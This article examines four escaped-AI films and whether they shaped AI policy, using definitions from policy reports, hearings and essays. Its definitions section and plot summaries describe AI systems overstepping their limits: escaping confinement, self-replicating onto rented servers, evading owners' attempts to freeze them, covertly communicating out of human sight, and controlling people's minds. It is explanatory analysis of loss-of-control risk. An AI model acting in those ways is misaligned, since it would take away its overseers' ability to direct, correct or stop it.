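# Escaped-AI films of 2014 to 2023 and their influence on AI policy

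## The four films and the ways a film can reach policy makers

In escaped-AI films, an artificial intelligence (AI) gets out of the control of the people who built it. The story goes back at least to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and in which the machines rebel against their masters and destroy them. The *Terminator* films have told a similar story since 1984. In December 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published the review *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The review describes an analysis of a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring motif in films about AI.

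The four films are *Her*, *Transcendence*, *Ex Machina* and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. They came out in the decade when governments went from having almost no AI policy to writing a great deal of it. The last film comes up in policy discussions because of a report that President Joe Biden watched it at the Camp David presidential retreat before he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023.

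### The films

Spike Jonze wrote and directed *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's AI operating system, which later leaves him. The film opened in six American cinemas on 18 December 2013, in time to qualify for that season's Oscars, and expanded to 1,729 on 10 January 2014. About 87 per cent of its takings in the United States and Canada came after that expansion, so most people who saw it in a cinema there saw it in 2014.

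Wally Pfister's *Transcendence*, about a dying scientist whose colleagues upload his mind to a computer, opened in the United States on 18 April 2014. Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* is about a humanoid robot that persuades a visitor to help it out of a locked house. It first screened in London in December 2014, which is why some sources call it a 2014 film, and opened in Britain on 21 January 2015 and in the United States on 10 April 2015. Christopher McQuarrie's *Dead Reckoning* premiered in Rome on 19 June 2023 and opened in the United States on 12 July. Its villain is the Entity, an AI loose in the world's computer networks.

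The four films drew audiences of very different sizes. The Numbers, a film-industry database, lists worldwide takings of $38.3 million for *Ex Machina* (2015), $48.0 million for *Her* (2014), $103.0 million for *Transcendence* (2014) and $565.4 million for *Mission: Impossible Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023). In the United States and Canada, *Dead Reckoning* took $172.6 million, while the three earlier films took between $23 million and $26 million each. Tickets cost a little over eight dollars when the earlier films were released, so each sold roughly three million, equal to less than one per cent of the two countries' population. Discs, television and streaming added viewers later.

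### Escape, self-replication and rogue AI

An AI system escapes when it gets beyond the place, hardware or restrictions in which its makers meant to keep it. Suppose a company tests a new model on computers that should have no internet connection, but an engineer misconfigures one of them and the model, while looking for a file, reaches a server outside the company. The model has escaped, even if it was only doing its assigned task. A person can also cause an escape without any action by the system. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, points out that a leak or a hack could quickly spread an AI system beyond its developers' control, because anyone can copy and paste it.

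Self-replication means that an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer as well as producing text) must set up a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica needs the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the application code and the software environment in which they run. For example, an agent told to keep a busy website responsive might rent a second server, install itself there and start the copy. Stolen weights stored on a disk would not count, and neither would copies that a company starts in its own data centre.

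A rogue AI is a system that pursues its own goals and that nobody can reliably direct or stop. An example would be a trading program that keeps placing orders after its owners have withdrawn its authority, and moves the money each time they try to freeze the account. A chatbot that gives terrible advice is not rogue in this sense, because its operator can switch it off.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. The model that reached the outside server has escaped, but it has made no copies, and it is not rogue if its developers can still shut it down. The trading program might be rogue without leaving its owners' hardware.

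Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses it for scenarios where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from the passive kind, in which people hand over important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that people could also deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing highly autonomous systems.

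Films tend to blur the different ways an AI can escape human control, but the right response depends largely on what has moved. If a robot walks out of a building, there is one body to find, and the remedy is locks, guards and a search. If a program copies itself, finding one copy achieves little, and the useful defences are network monitoring, tight security around the model's weights and some check on who rents computing power. In a third case, nothing moves. For example, a system in a known data centre was supposed to advise a country's electricity operators, but now issues commands to the power stations directly. The engineers can no longer follow its decisions well enough to overrule them, and shutting it down would black out the country. A rule made earlier, about which decisions a machine may take and how people can take them back, would help.

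That gives a first, crude test for any claim of influence: whether the policy addresses the kind of escape that the film shows.

### Four routes from film to policy

The Royal Society review describes several ways in which stories might affect policy. Prevalent narratives can influence policy makers directly, or indirectly because officials respond to the stories that resonate with the public. The review also describes films as "hooks" for researchers and as stock images for the press. It drew on four workshops with more than 150 participants, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. It therefore records informed opinion about these effects and does not measure how often they occur.

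The most direct route is that an official sees the film and acts differently afterwards. The evidence for this is mainly testimony. A person who heard the official connect the film to a decision is a much better witness than a colleague who later heard about the screening, but even a good witness may establish only that the official watched the film, or that it added to a worry the official already had. Researchers can check the testimony against dated drafts. The claim is stronger if a provision that addresses the film's plot first appears in a draft after the screening, and weaker if staff had already written that provision or had taken it from an earlier bill or an agency's standing proposal.

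Experts can also use a film as a news peg, a current event that gives them an occasion to publish an argument they already held. On 1 May 2014, thirteen days after *Transcendence* opened in America, *The Independent* ran an article on the future of AI by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with the film's title in the headline. Experts don't have to admire a film to use it this way. The Royal Society suggested that AI researchers can use the implausibility of a popular story to introduce a more accurate account. Evidence of this kind of influence would include the publication date, a mention of the film, and some sign that officials read the piece, such as a citation in a parliamentary report. An earlier article by the same people making the same case would count against the film's importance, because it would show that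 the film had affected the timing and perhaps the readership, but not the argument.

A film can also reach policy makers as shorthand, when people in a debate use its title or a character to stand for a whole line of argument. "Skynet" (the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films), for example, stands for military AI out of control. The Royal Society found that in Britain the Terminator is the image of choice for many news outlets when they discuss AI safety. A speaker may name a film to make a danger vivid or to make it sound childish. The second use has consequences too. The Institute for Security and Technology writes in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that people in AI policy often think of loss of control as a speculative risk, closer to science fiction. Shorthand is the easiest route to document, since anyone can search hearings, speeches and memoranda for a title, but it is also easy to overrate.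 A reference may be decoration in a speech whose conclusions the speaker reached years before, or it may come from a journalist's question rather than from the official. A record of people reasoning from the film would be more persuasive, for instance by asking whether a proposed rule would have stopped the machine in it.

The longest route runs through public opinion. A film changes what many people believe about AI, and officials respond to those people. The best evidence for the first link would come from showing a film to a randomly chosen group and not to others. The next best would be a survey repeated with the same questions before and after a release. A single survey can show that a belief is common, but not where it came from. *Scary Robots*, by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, for example, examines what the British public believes AI is and how far people subscribe to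 the utopian and dystopian stories told about it. That is necessary groundwork, but someone who expects machines to take over may have got the idea from a film, a newspaper or a relative. Evidence for the second link would be officials citing public worry as a reason for acting. If opinion stays flat after a release, or shifts just as much among people who never saw the film, this route looks doubtful.

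A film probably needs millions of viewers to change national opinion, but the direct route needs only one well-placed policy maker to see it.

Influence is hard to trace by any of these routes, for two reasons. First, a film may contribute to a government's decision not to act, which usually leaves less to examine than a law does. The Royal Society warned that false fears could lead to over-regulation or to officials spending time on unnecessary rules, and that false expectations could lead governments to leave an industry alone when it needs intervention. Second, ideas also travel from experts to films. The Numbers lists two technical consultants for *Transcendence*, Jose Carmena and Michel Maharbiz, both engineering professors at Berkeley. When a film and a policy document describe the same danger, both may have got it from researchers rather than one taking it from the other.

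### AI policy from 2014 to the end of 2023

When *Her* went into wide release, no country had a national AI strategy. The table lists the films' openings alongside the main policy events and a few public events that shaped the debate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2014 | *Her* opens widely in the United States |
| 18 April 2014 | *Transcendence* opens in the United States |
| 1 May 2014 | *The Independent* publishes the article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek |
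| 21 January and 10 April 2015 | *Ex Machina* opens in Britain, then in the United States |
| October 2016 | The Obama White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* |
| March 2017 | Canada launches the first national AI strategy |
| July 2017 | China publishes its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| 16 April 2018 | A House of Lords committee publishes its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* |
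| February 2019 | President Trump signs an executive order to promote American AI |
| May 2019 | The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopts principles for AI |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| October 2022 | The Biden White House publishes its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which is not binding |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks |
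| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| May 2023 | Leading AI researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 12 July 2023 | *Dead Reckoning* opens in the United States |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make safety promises to the White House, known as the voluntary commitments |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI ("the 2023 order"), which President Trump revoked in January 2025 |
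| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act |

The influence of the older films and the newest one is hard to judge for opposite reasons. Nearly ten years passed between the wide release of *Her* and the 2023 order, and in that time ChatGPT alone gave officials ample reason to think about AI. *Dead Reckoning* came out only nine days before the voluntary commitments and 110 days before the order. This left less time for other causes to intervene, but it makes it more likely that drafting had begun before the film's release.

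## Her: an AI that outgrows its users and leaves

*Her* takes place in a slightly futuristic Los Angeles. Theodore Twombly, who is going through a divorce, writes other people's personal letters for a living. He buys a new operating system for his computer and handheld device, and it talks to him in the voice of Scarlett Johansson. By the end of the film, it has left him, and every other operating system of its kind has gone too.

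### How Samantha changes

In Jonze's screenplay *Her* (2011), the operating system goes through several stages, which the finished film keeps with small differences in the dialogue. It begins as a product called OS ONE, which Elements Software advertises in a subway station as the first artificially intelligent operating system and as a consciousness. Theodore installs it at home and answers a few questions, including one about his mother. The system names itself Samantha after reading a book of baby names in two hundredths of a second. When he asks how she works, Samantha says she draws on the personalities of the programmers who wrote her but grows through experience. With his permission, she then goes through his hard drive, old emails and contacts.

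Film Colossus' *Her*, a question-and-answer guide to the film, describes the developers as accidentally creating a self-sustaining digital consciousness. That seems only half right, because consciousness and growth were the product's selling points. Only the extent of the growth may have been accidental.

Samantha soon starts doing things nobody asked for. She picks out the best of Theodore's letters, sends them to a publisher under his name, and tells him only when an acceptance arrives. He is delighted, and the film treats it as a kindness, but it is also a case of an AI system impersonating its user in correspondence.

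Samantha then joins a physics book club. At a picnic she makes the humans uneasy by saying she is glad that she can be anywhere and everywhere at once and isn't stuck in a body that will die. She later introduces Theodore to Alan Watts while they are on holiday in a snowbound cabin. Watts was a philosopher who died in the 1970s, and a group of operating systems has rebuilt him from his writings as a "hyper-intelligent" program. He and Samantha have been holding a few dozen conversations at the same time. Samantha admits that she is changing faster now and that this unsettles her. She asks whether Theodore minds if she and Watts continue "post-verbally", which sounds to him like tones and static, and he goes for a walk. By this point in the film, AI systems are building other AI systems and communicating in a way that no human can follow.

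Later, Theodore's device shows the message "Operating System Not Found". He panics and runs through the city until Samantha calls. She explains that she shut down for an update and had emailed him so as not to disturb him at work. She and a group of other operating systems had written an upgrade that lets them "move past matter as our processing platform". Theodore notices the word "we" and asks whether she is talking to anyone else at that moment. She says she is talking to 8,316 others. When he asks whether she is in love with anyone else, she says yes, with 641 others.

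Retellings blur what Samantha's two figures count. Theodore asks about people and operating systems together, so 8,316 is the number of conversations she is having with either at that moment. Film Colossus gives the same two figures but describes all 8,316 as people. SF Encyclopedia's *Her* reports more than 8,000 relationships, of which 641 are love affairs. In the dialogue, 641 answers a separate question about how many others she loves, and nothing she says limits it to humans. She adds that she began falling in love with others over the last few weeks and can't stop it.

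Finally, Samantha tells Theodore that all the operating systems are leaving. She compares herself to someone reading a book she loves so slowly that the spaces between the words have become almost infinite. She says it would be hard to explain where she is going. Theodore's friend Amy has lost her operating system too, and the film ends with the two of them on a roof at sunrise.

Critics tend to conflate the upgrade with the departure. In a 2017 essay, the literary scholar Paula Murphy writes that the romance apparently ends as a direct result of the move beyond matter, and according to SF Encyclopedia, Samantha leaves because an upgrade is about to happen. In the screenplay, the upgrade comes first and Samantha still talks to Theodore afterwards, on the subway steps and again at home, so the change of hardware does not by itself cut the systems off from people.

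### Whether this is an escape

Samantha certainly gets beyond her hardware. But whether this counts as escape also depends on whether her makers meant to confine her, and it is hard to find anyone who did. Elements sold her as something to connect to a customer's whole life, so she is never kept in a locked laboratory or on a closed test network. The company plays no part in the ending, where no engineer tries to recall the product and no official asks where it went.

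"Rogue AI" fits better, though the term sounds odd for such an affectionate character. Samantha pursues her own ends, and nobody can direct or stop her, although the only person who tries is a customer who loves her. Self-replication is harder to judge because the film never reveals whether she runs as thousands of copies or as one program, which could serve thousands of people at once without installing itself on other computers, as any large website does.

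Nobody comes under attack in Her. Murphy observes that none of the characters portrays Samantha as threatening or frightening, which sets the film apart from Hollywood's many stories of artificial monsters. The closest anyone comes to injury is when Theodore falls on the pavement while running to find a signal. The harm is that customers lose an assistant, and some of them a friend or a lover, at about the same time and with almost no warning. A regulator in the film's Los Angeles would probably start with what a company owes to people who depend on its product, such as notice, some continuity of service, and perhaps limits on encouraging attachment.

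*SF Encyclopedia* gives a much darker reading, calling *Her* "a film about grooming". It suggests that the operating systems have tidied up their humans and made them content, ready for a time when people no longer understand the systems that keep them alive. If that is right, people lose control while cheerfully handing over their inboxes, careers and love lives, well before the systems leave. This would be an example of what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control, which fits most of the film better than escape does. However, the entry goes beyond the screenplay in suggesting that the departed systems will keep monitoring people.

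### What the film leaves unexplained

The largest gap is where the systems run after the upgrade. Before it, Samantha depends on ordinary equipment. Murphy points out that cables somewhere must carry her information, and cites the scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who insists that information always needs a medium. After the upgrade, the film has only the phrase about moving past matter, which describes no computer that anyone knows how to build. SF Encyclopedia calls this escape from matter "totally unexamined" and complains that science fiction generally uses the device as an easy way to end a story.

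An investigator would also want to know who owned the machines Samantha ran on, whether anything stayed behind on them, whether Elements could have switched the systems off, and whether it tried.

The AIs' motive for leaving is also unclear. In his review *Our personal AI companions of the future*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, then a director of engineering at Google, argued that by the end Samantha could keep up her relationship with Theodore using a trivial part of her capacity, so she has no need to leave. He also found her progress too fast. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and a rough doubling in capability each year after that, whereas the film seems to span a year or less. Spike Art Magazine asked instead why such systems would want anything to do with humans at all. The film gives no basis for choosing between these views. Because it doesn't explain where the AIs go or why, anyone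 writing rules about containment would find little in it to use.

Kurzweil's review is also an early example of an expert using the attention around *Her* to talk about AI companionship. *Computer dating* (Child, 2014) reported the review in *The Guardian* on 20 February 2014, while the film was up for the Oscars, and led with the prediction that romance with an AI might be possible by 2029. Kurzweil did not get his forecasts from the film. In the review, he refers to his existing timeline and his own patents on touch in virtual reality. He brought up the AI's departure mainly to object to it.

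### The dispute over Scarlett Johansson's voice

A decade later the film drew OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, into a dispute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had named *Her* as his favourite film in a 2023 interview. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes him calling it "incredibly prophetic" about how people would interact with AI, which in the film they do by talking to it. This is better evidence of influence than exists for most films, because Altman said it himself, before the dispute. He did not make government policy, but OpenAI was one of the seven companies behind the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

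In September 2023 Altman asked Johansson to lend her voice to ChatGPT, and she declined. By her account, he asked again two days before OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. After the launch Altman posted a single word, "her", which Sportskeeda dates to 13 May. Many listeners thought that Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, sounded like Johansson, and she found it "eerily similar" (Fortune, 2024). Her lawyers wrote to OpenAI twice to ask how it had made the voice, but the letters did not lead to a lawsuit. Johansson made the affair public on 20 May, hours after OpenAI announced that it would pause Sky. *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (Gerut, 2024) reports her statement that her lawyers had contacted the company before it announced the pause.

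OpenAI denied any imitation. In a post quoted in Marie Claire's *Scarlett Johansson Is "Shocked, Angered" Over ChatGPT Voice*, the company said Sky's voice belonged to a different professional actress speaking in her own natural voice, and withheld her name to protect her privacy. Altman added that OpenAI had cast her before anyone approached Johansson, and apologised for not communicating better. Johansson took Altman's one-word post as a hint that the resemblance was deliberate. That post shows that he wanted people to think of *Her* when he launched the product, but it isn't evidence of how the company chose the voice months earlier, so OpenAI's account could still be true.

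Johansson ended her statement with a call for legislation to protect individual rights. A group of American senators had already published a draft of one such bill, the NO FAKES Act, in October 2023, seven months before the dispute. The bill would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness, and the senators formally introduced it in July 2024. The dispute gave supporters of such a law a famous example, but the idea for the bill did not come from it.

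The plot of *Her* had very little to do with Johansson's complaint about voice likeness. She would have had much the same complaint if she had voiced a talking car in a cartoon and a carmaker had then released a product with a similar voice. The film mattered because it made her voice the obvious one for a friendly AI, and because Altman alluded to it in public. Voice likeness does connect *Her* to a policy argument, but the connection depends on a performer's rights and Altman's liking for the film.

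### Companion chatbots in the House of Lords

*Her* seems more likely to have influenced policy through its portrayal of emotional dependence, which is what most of the film is about. On 5 June 2026 the House of Lords debated the impact of AI on human relationships and society, on a motion from the Archbishop of Canterbury. The debate was an obvious occasion to mention *Her*, but none of the thirteen speeches reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does so.

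Some speakers cited fiction. A former science minister recommended C. S. Lewis's *That Hideous Strength* and Gore Vidal's *Kalki*, a novel about a religious fanatic with a bioweapon, and Lord Ahmad quoted Captain Kirk of *Star Trek*. But on chatbots as companions, the speakers relied on surveys and on people they had met. Lord Knight cited a survey of 1,000 boys aged 12 to 16, in which 26 per cent preferred the attention of an AI companion to real human connection. Another peer reported that around one in eight British users of generative AI treat it as someone to talk to or as a friend. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) carries another speech from the same day, in which Baroness Uddin described a bright 15-year-old from east London who had told her that her best friend was a chatbot.

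Lord Tarassenko, an AI researcher for nearly four decades, came closest to proposing a rule about the film's subject. He wanted companies to release chatbots only with guardrails that stop people from forming attachments to them, by regulation if necessary. Such a rule would have kept Samantha off the market. But he based his case on real teenagers' dependence on chatbots and on tragic outcomes in extreme cases, which are better reasons than a film could supply. Peers might have had *Her* in mind, but none of the arguments in these speeches depends on it. One debate also can't show how often legislators elsewhere cite the film, especially in the United States, which had its own debates about companion chatbots in 2025 and 2026.

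No one mentions the escape plot either, though one passage comes very close to it. Lord Knight warned that superintelligent systems could act outside human control and "learn their own language to collaborate with each other", which is almost exactly what Samantha and Alan Watts do in the cabin. He had just urged the House to listen to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had recently called for "a brake" on AI. Another peer, worried about losing control of advanced AI, recommended a recent book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to anyone who wanted several sleepless nights.

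## Transcendence: an uploaded mind on the internet and the scientists' warning tied to the film

The AI in *Transcendence* starts out as Will Caster, a well-known AI researcher played by Johnny Depp, whose wife Evelyn copies his mind into a computer. The film did badly in cinemas, opening fourth in the United States and Canada with $10.9 million in its first weekend. But at about the same time, four eminent scientists used it to introduce a warning about real AI, and at least two of them, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, have been prominent in arguments about AI policy ever since.

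### How the upload spreads

An extremist group called Revolutionary Independence From Technology, or RIFT, attacks several AI laboratories at once, and one of its members shoots Will with a bullet laced with polonium. He has at most a month to live. Evelyn decides to record his mind and load it into the quantum computer their project built, although their friend and colleague Max Waters doubts the result would really be Will. After Will's body dies, the program speaks and soon asks for an internet connection so that it can grow. Max wants to shut it down, but Evelyn tells him to leave.

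Seth Baum's *Film Review* (2014) points out that RIFT brings about much of what it fears. Will would not have been uploaded if RIFT had not shot him. When RIFT's members then come for the machine, Evelyn quickly sends the program onto the internet by satellite before they destroy the equipment. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, calls the program "Upload Will" to distinguish it from the man.

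The upload next makes money on the stock market. Evelyn uses the money to build a large underground computing centre in Brightwood, a remote desert town. Over two years there, the upload develops new medicine, energy sources and nanotechnology. It heals sick and injured people with tiny particles that also make them much stronger. RIFT posts a video of one patient lifting an 800-pound object, hoping to horrify the public, but some viewers volunteer for the same treatment. The particles also let the upload connect to the patients' minds and control them from a distance, which frightens Evelyn. By then the particles are spreading through water and on the wind, and clearing up pollution.

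Evelyn joins Max, RIFT and the American government in a plan to destroy the uploaded Will with a computer virus. She infects herself and goes back to Brightwood, where Will meets her in a newly printed human body. Artillery wounds her fatally and knocks out most of the power. RIFT's leader threatens to kill Max unless Will takes the virus, but Will has only enough power left to either heal Evelyn or upload the virus. He uploads the virus, which brings down computer networks across the world, and he and Evelyn die together.

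Evelyn, who has just lost her husband, lets this AI out because of love and an emergency. Once outside, it extends itself through the world's networked computers, which comes close to self-replication, and it also counts as rogue. Baum stresses that the virus succeeds only because the upload decides to accept it. Stronger locks on the laboratory would have kept RIFT out for longer but would not have stopped Evelyn, who had the keys. The useful precaution would have been a rule that no researcher may connect a new system to the internet alone.

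### Borrowed and invented parts

Much of what the characters argue about comes from real debates. For example, Will and Evelyn refuse public funding, while their former mentor works at a national laboratory. Baum and two colleagues raised a similar issue in a study published in 2011, which asked AI experts whether harmful AI was most likely to come from the American military, a private company or an open-source project. The experts tended to choose the military or open source, but disagreed about which of the two was worse.

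Real AI developers could also rush their decision, as Evelyn does. Baum argues that they should launch a powerful AI only after long reflection and safety testing, but that competition could cut this short, especially if the first system to launch would dominate the rest. The launch might also be irreversible. He considers the film's scenario fairly mild, because the upload's power grows slowly enough for people to notice and organise. Researchers call this a "soft takeoff", and many expected a real AI to leave less time.

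In the film's running joke, someone asks an AI to prove that it is self-aware, and the AI asks whether the questioner can prove their own self-awareness. Philosophers and neuroscientists have no agreed test for self-awareness.

Three experts questioned the film's technology. In The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about ‘conscious’ machines* (2014), based on radio interviews from that spring, Russell said that the upload was the hardest part to believe. The characters attach perhaps 25 electrodes to Will's scalp and drill into his brain a little, but a brain has billions of neurons and trillions of connections. Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, added that nobody could yet accurately simulate a worm with 302 nerve cells. The AI expert Barney Pell objected that the film's self-organising particles might well break the laws of physics.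 The virus is also convenient, since a single program wipes out both the AI and the internet.

Russell and Koch nevertheless thought that the film's main worry was sound. A machine that could improve its own software and hardware might soon far exceed human understanding and become hard to predict or control. Such a machine wouldn't need to start from a human brain, so the upload, although it gives the film its love story, is a misleading guide to where dangerous AI might come from.

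### Whether the upload is malign

The characters eventually agree that they must destroy the upload. Baum was unsure whether they were right, and he called this the most interesting question in the film.

Baum's answer depends on how long the damage lasts. If the internet and other electronics never come back, humanity stays on Earth, where it can last no more than about a billion years. With them, it might settle space and last many times longer. The upload was heading toward that, it seemed happy, and so far it had healed people and cleaned rivers. On those assumptions, he concluded, the characters made a terrible mistake. But if people can rebuild the networks, he concluded that the characters were right, because they bought time to think and would be better informed at the next launch.

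Baum counts the patients as healthier, stronger and at least as happy, but his list of considerations oddly omits the upload's ability to take over their minds, which turned Evelyn against it. Anyone who gives that ability much weight could side with the characters even if the blackout were permanent. A good record over two years is also weak evidence about a system that needed human help throughout.

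The film leans towards a kinder view of the uploaded mind. As he dies, Will explains that he was repairing the natural world for Evelyn, who had always wanted to do so. Three years later, Max finds that some of the particles have survived in the couple's old garden, shielded by a metal cage, and a drop of water from a sunflower cleans the oil out of a puddle. This makes *Transcendence* an awkward film to use in a campaign against dangerous AI, because a viewer could reasonably conclude that people had panicked and killed something good.

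### The scientists' article

Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published their warning twice. The first version appeared in the Huffington Post, an American news site, around the film's opening weekend and no later than 22 April 2014, when a blogger reposted it as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). The blogger remarked that Hawking rarely put his name to an opinion piece, let alone one about a blockbuster. The Independent published the second version, *Stephen Hawking*, in Britain on 1 May, under a headline that began with his name.

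Both versions open with the film, its stars and their "clashing visions" of the future. The scientists then warn that it is "tempting to dismiss the notion of highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction", and that doing so could be humanity's worst mistake. They thus present the film as a reason readers might not take the subject seriously.

The argument begins with existing technology. Self-driving cars, digital assistants such as Siri and a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* were early results of an arms race in information technology, and much larger advances would probably follow. The benefits could include an end to war, disease and poverty. In the near term, armies might build weapons that choose their own targets. Later, AI could bring great wealth and great disruption to the economy.

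Looking further ahead, the scientists found no physical law that would prevent a machine from out-thinking a human brain. They cited the mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine of superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. They noted that Depp's character calls this "transcendence", and added that it might happen differently than in the film. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether it could be controlled at all.

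In their best-known passage, they compared AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, but was treating AI more or less that way. They wanted more research and named four institutes already doing some. They mentioned a campaign for a treaty against autonomous weapons, but proposed no law or regulator for AI in general.

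The four men had ties to two of those institutes. A notice by Moss (2014) for Cambridge's philosophy faculty identified Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Tegmark was also a founder of the new Future of Life Institute, and the other three were on its scientific advisory board. The biographical notes under both versions of the article list university posts, books and prizes, but none of these connections. The connections don't weaken the article's argument, but they suggest that it was part of a campaign already under way.

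*Beware of Super Machines* (2014), a copy of the full American text on another blog, differs slightly from the Independent's British version. The film "debuts this weekend" in the American text and is "playing in cinemas" in the British one. The Independent also changed the "worst mistake ever" to the worst "in history" and the aliens' "text message" to a "message". It cut the phrase "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" from the last sentence, which called on everyone to ask what they could do. The argument is otherwise the same.

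The headline changed more. The American headline made a pun on the film's title. The Independent's headline put Hawking's name before a quoted sentence about how *Transcendence* looks at the implications of AI, but that sentence doesn't appear in the article. A reader who saw only the headline would think Hawking had recommended the film.

### The reaction

TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* said it was "certain the movie got him thinking". The scientists' article doesn't support this, since none of the four says in it that the film changed his mind or even that he had seen it. *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, in the trade magazine Electronic Design, was more careful. Its writer admitted not having seen *Transcendence* and quoted a film critic instead.

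Other people left out the film or replaced it. One blogger quoted the second half of the article under the heading *We should take Skynet seriously*, although the scientists never mention Skynet. HuffPost Live held a video discussion, *Why Limitless Technology Could Be A Disaster*, which started from Hawking's warning and included Tegmark as a guest. In *Why “Intelligent” Computers Are Dumber Than Your Ten-Year-Old*, the wellness author Deepak Chopra admitted to smiling through most of the article because the gap between fiction and reality still looked wide to him.

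The film brought Russell some extra attention. On 29 April he published a second article about it in the Huffington Post, under a title that joked about an AI researcher enjoying his own execution. The radio hosts who interviewed him and Koch also used *Transcendence* to introduce the subject. In the interviews, Russell said that senior people in the field, who had never expressed concern in public, were telling him privately that they needed to take the issue very seriously.

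### Whether the authors needed the film

The obvious objection to giving *Transcendence* any credit is that these men already held their views and would have published them anyway. Russell, at least, already held his. Seven weeks before the film opened, he talked to the charity evaluator GiveWell about the risks of advanced AI. The notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), contain much of the later article: the huge potential benefits, the race to build the technology, the support for a ban on autonomous weapons, and the lack of organised research. Russell also suggested a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers to work out a technical framework that government science agencies might then fund.

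Russell's concern was older, though accounts differ on how old. TIME's *Stuart Russell* dates his preoccupation with the question "What if we succeed?" to roughly a decade before the profile. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, he has described AI as both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s. He told GiveWell that he ran a workshop on the field's long-term effects in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most of his colleagues weren't interested.

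It is less clear who had the idea for the article. Hawking's name drew attention to it, but in a blog post listed as *transcendence trailer* (2014), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström guessed that Tegmark had started it and done the writing, because it strongly resembled an earlier piece by Tegmark on the same theme in content and style. The guess is plausible, since Tegmark had a new institute to introduce to the public. If Häggström was right, the argument was already in print before the film provided an occasion to repeat it.

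In December 2014 Hawking warned about thinking machines again, this time without a link to a film, in a BBC interview that was partly about the new technology that helped him to communicate. Dowe (2014), in *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?*, wrote that this "revived the debate". The interview publicised his warning at least as well as the Johnny Depp film had.

Russell also had a reason to be wary of films. He told GiveWell that some researchers still didn't take the idea of advanced machines harming humanity seriously, partly because it had for years belonged to science fiction and to a fringe that mostly lacked technical credentials. Opening an article with a Hollywood thriller risked confirming that impression, so the scientists raised the comparison with science fiction themselves and rejected it in the next sentence.

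The second half of the objection, that the scientists would have published anyway, is probably also true, but they might not have published that month. The film gave them a news peg, which probably moved the article forward by weeks or months. It probably also drew some readers who would have skipped a piece about research priorities, though Hawking's name must have drawn many more.

Several parts of the article reappeared long after its connection to the film had faded. Hawking reused its closing sentence almost unchanged, including the industrialists and generals, when he endorsed Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). Russell reused the alien message in his own 2019 book. The line about AI as the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last, reappears in an interview with Russell, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025).

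Tegmark's *Life 3.0* borrows a small detail from *Transcendence*. The book opens with a story about a secret team of engineers who need their AI to earn money quickly. Some of them remember that the AI in the film made its first millions on the stock market. They decide against copying it, because new rules have limited their options and they can earn more by selling their own products. They also keep their main system off the internet for fear that it might break out, which is the precaution Evelyn abandons in the film.

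### From the article to the Senate

The Future of Life Institute became the most politically active of the four organisations. The release of *Transcendence* did not prompt its founding, since the scientists already named it in an article tied to the opening weekend. SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* describes how Tegmark founded the institute with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a Harvard student. Hawking joined its scientific advisory board at the start, and Tegmark's tribute, *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, recalls that he sometimes answered emails faster than Tegmark's graduate students.

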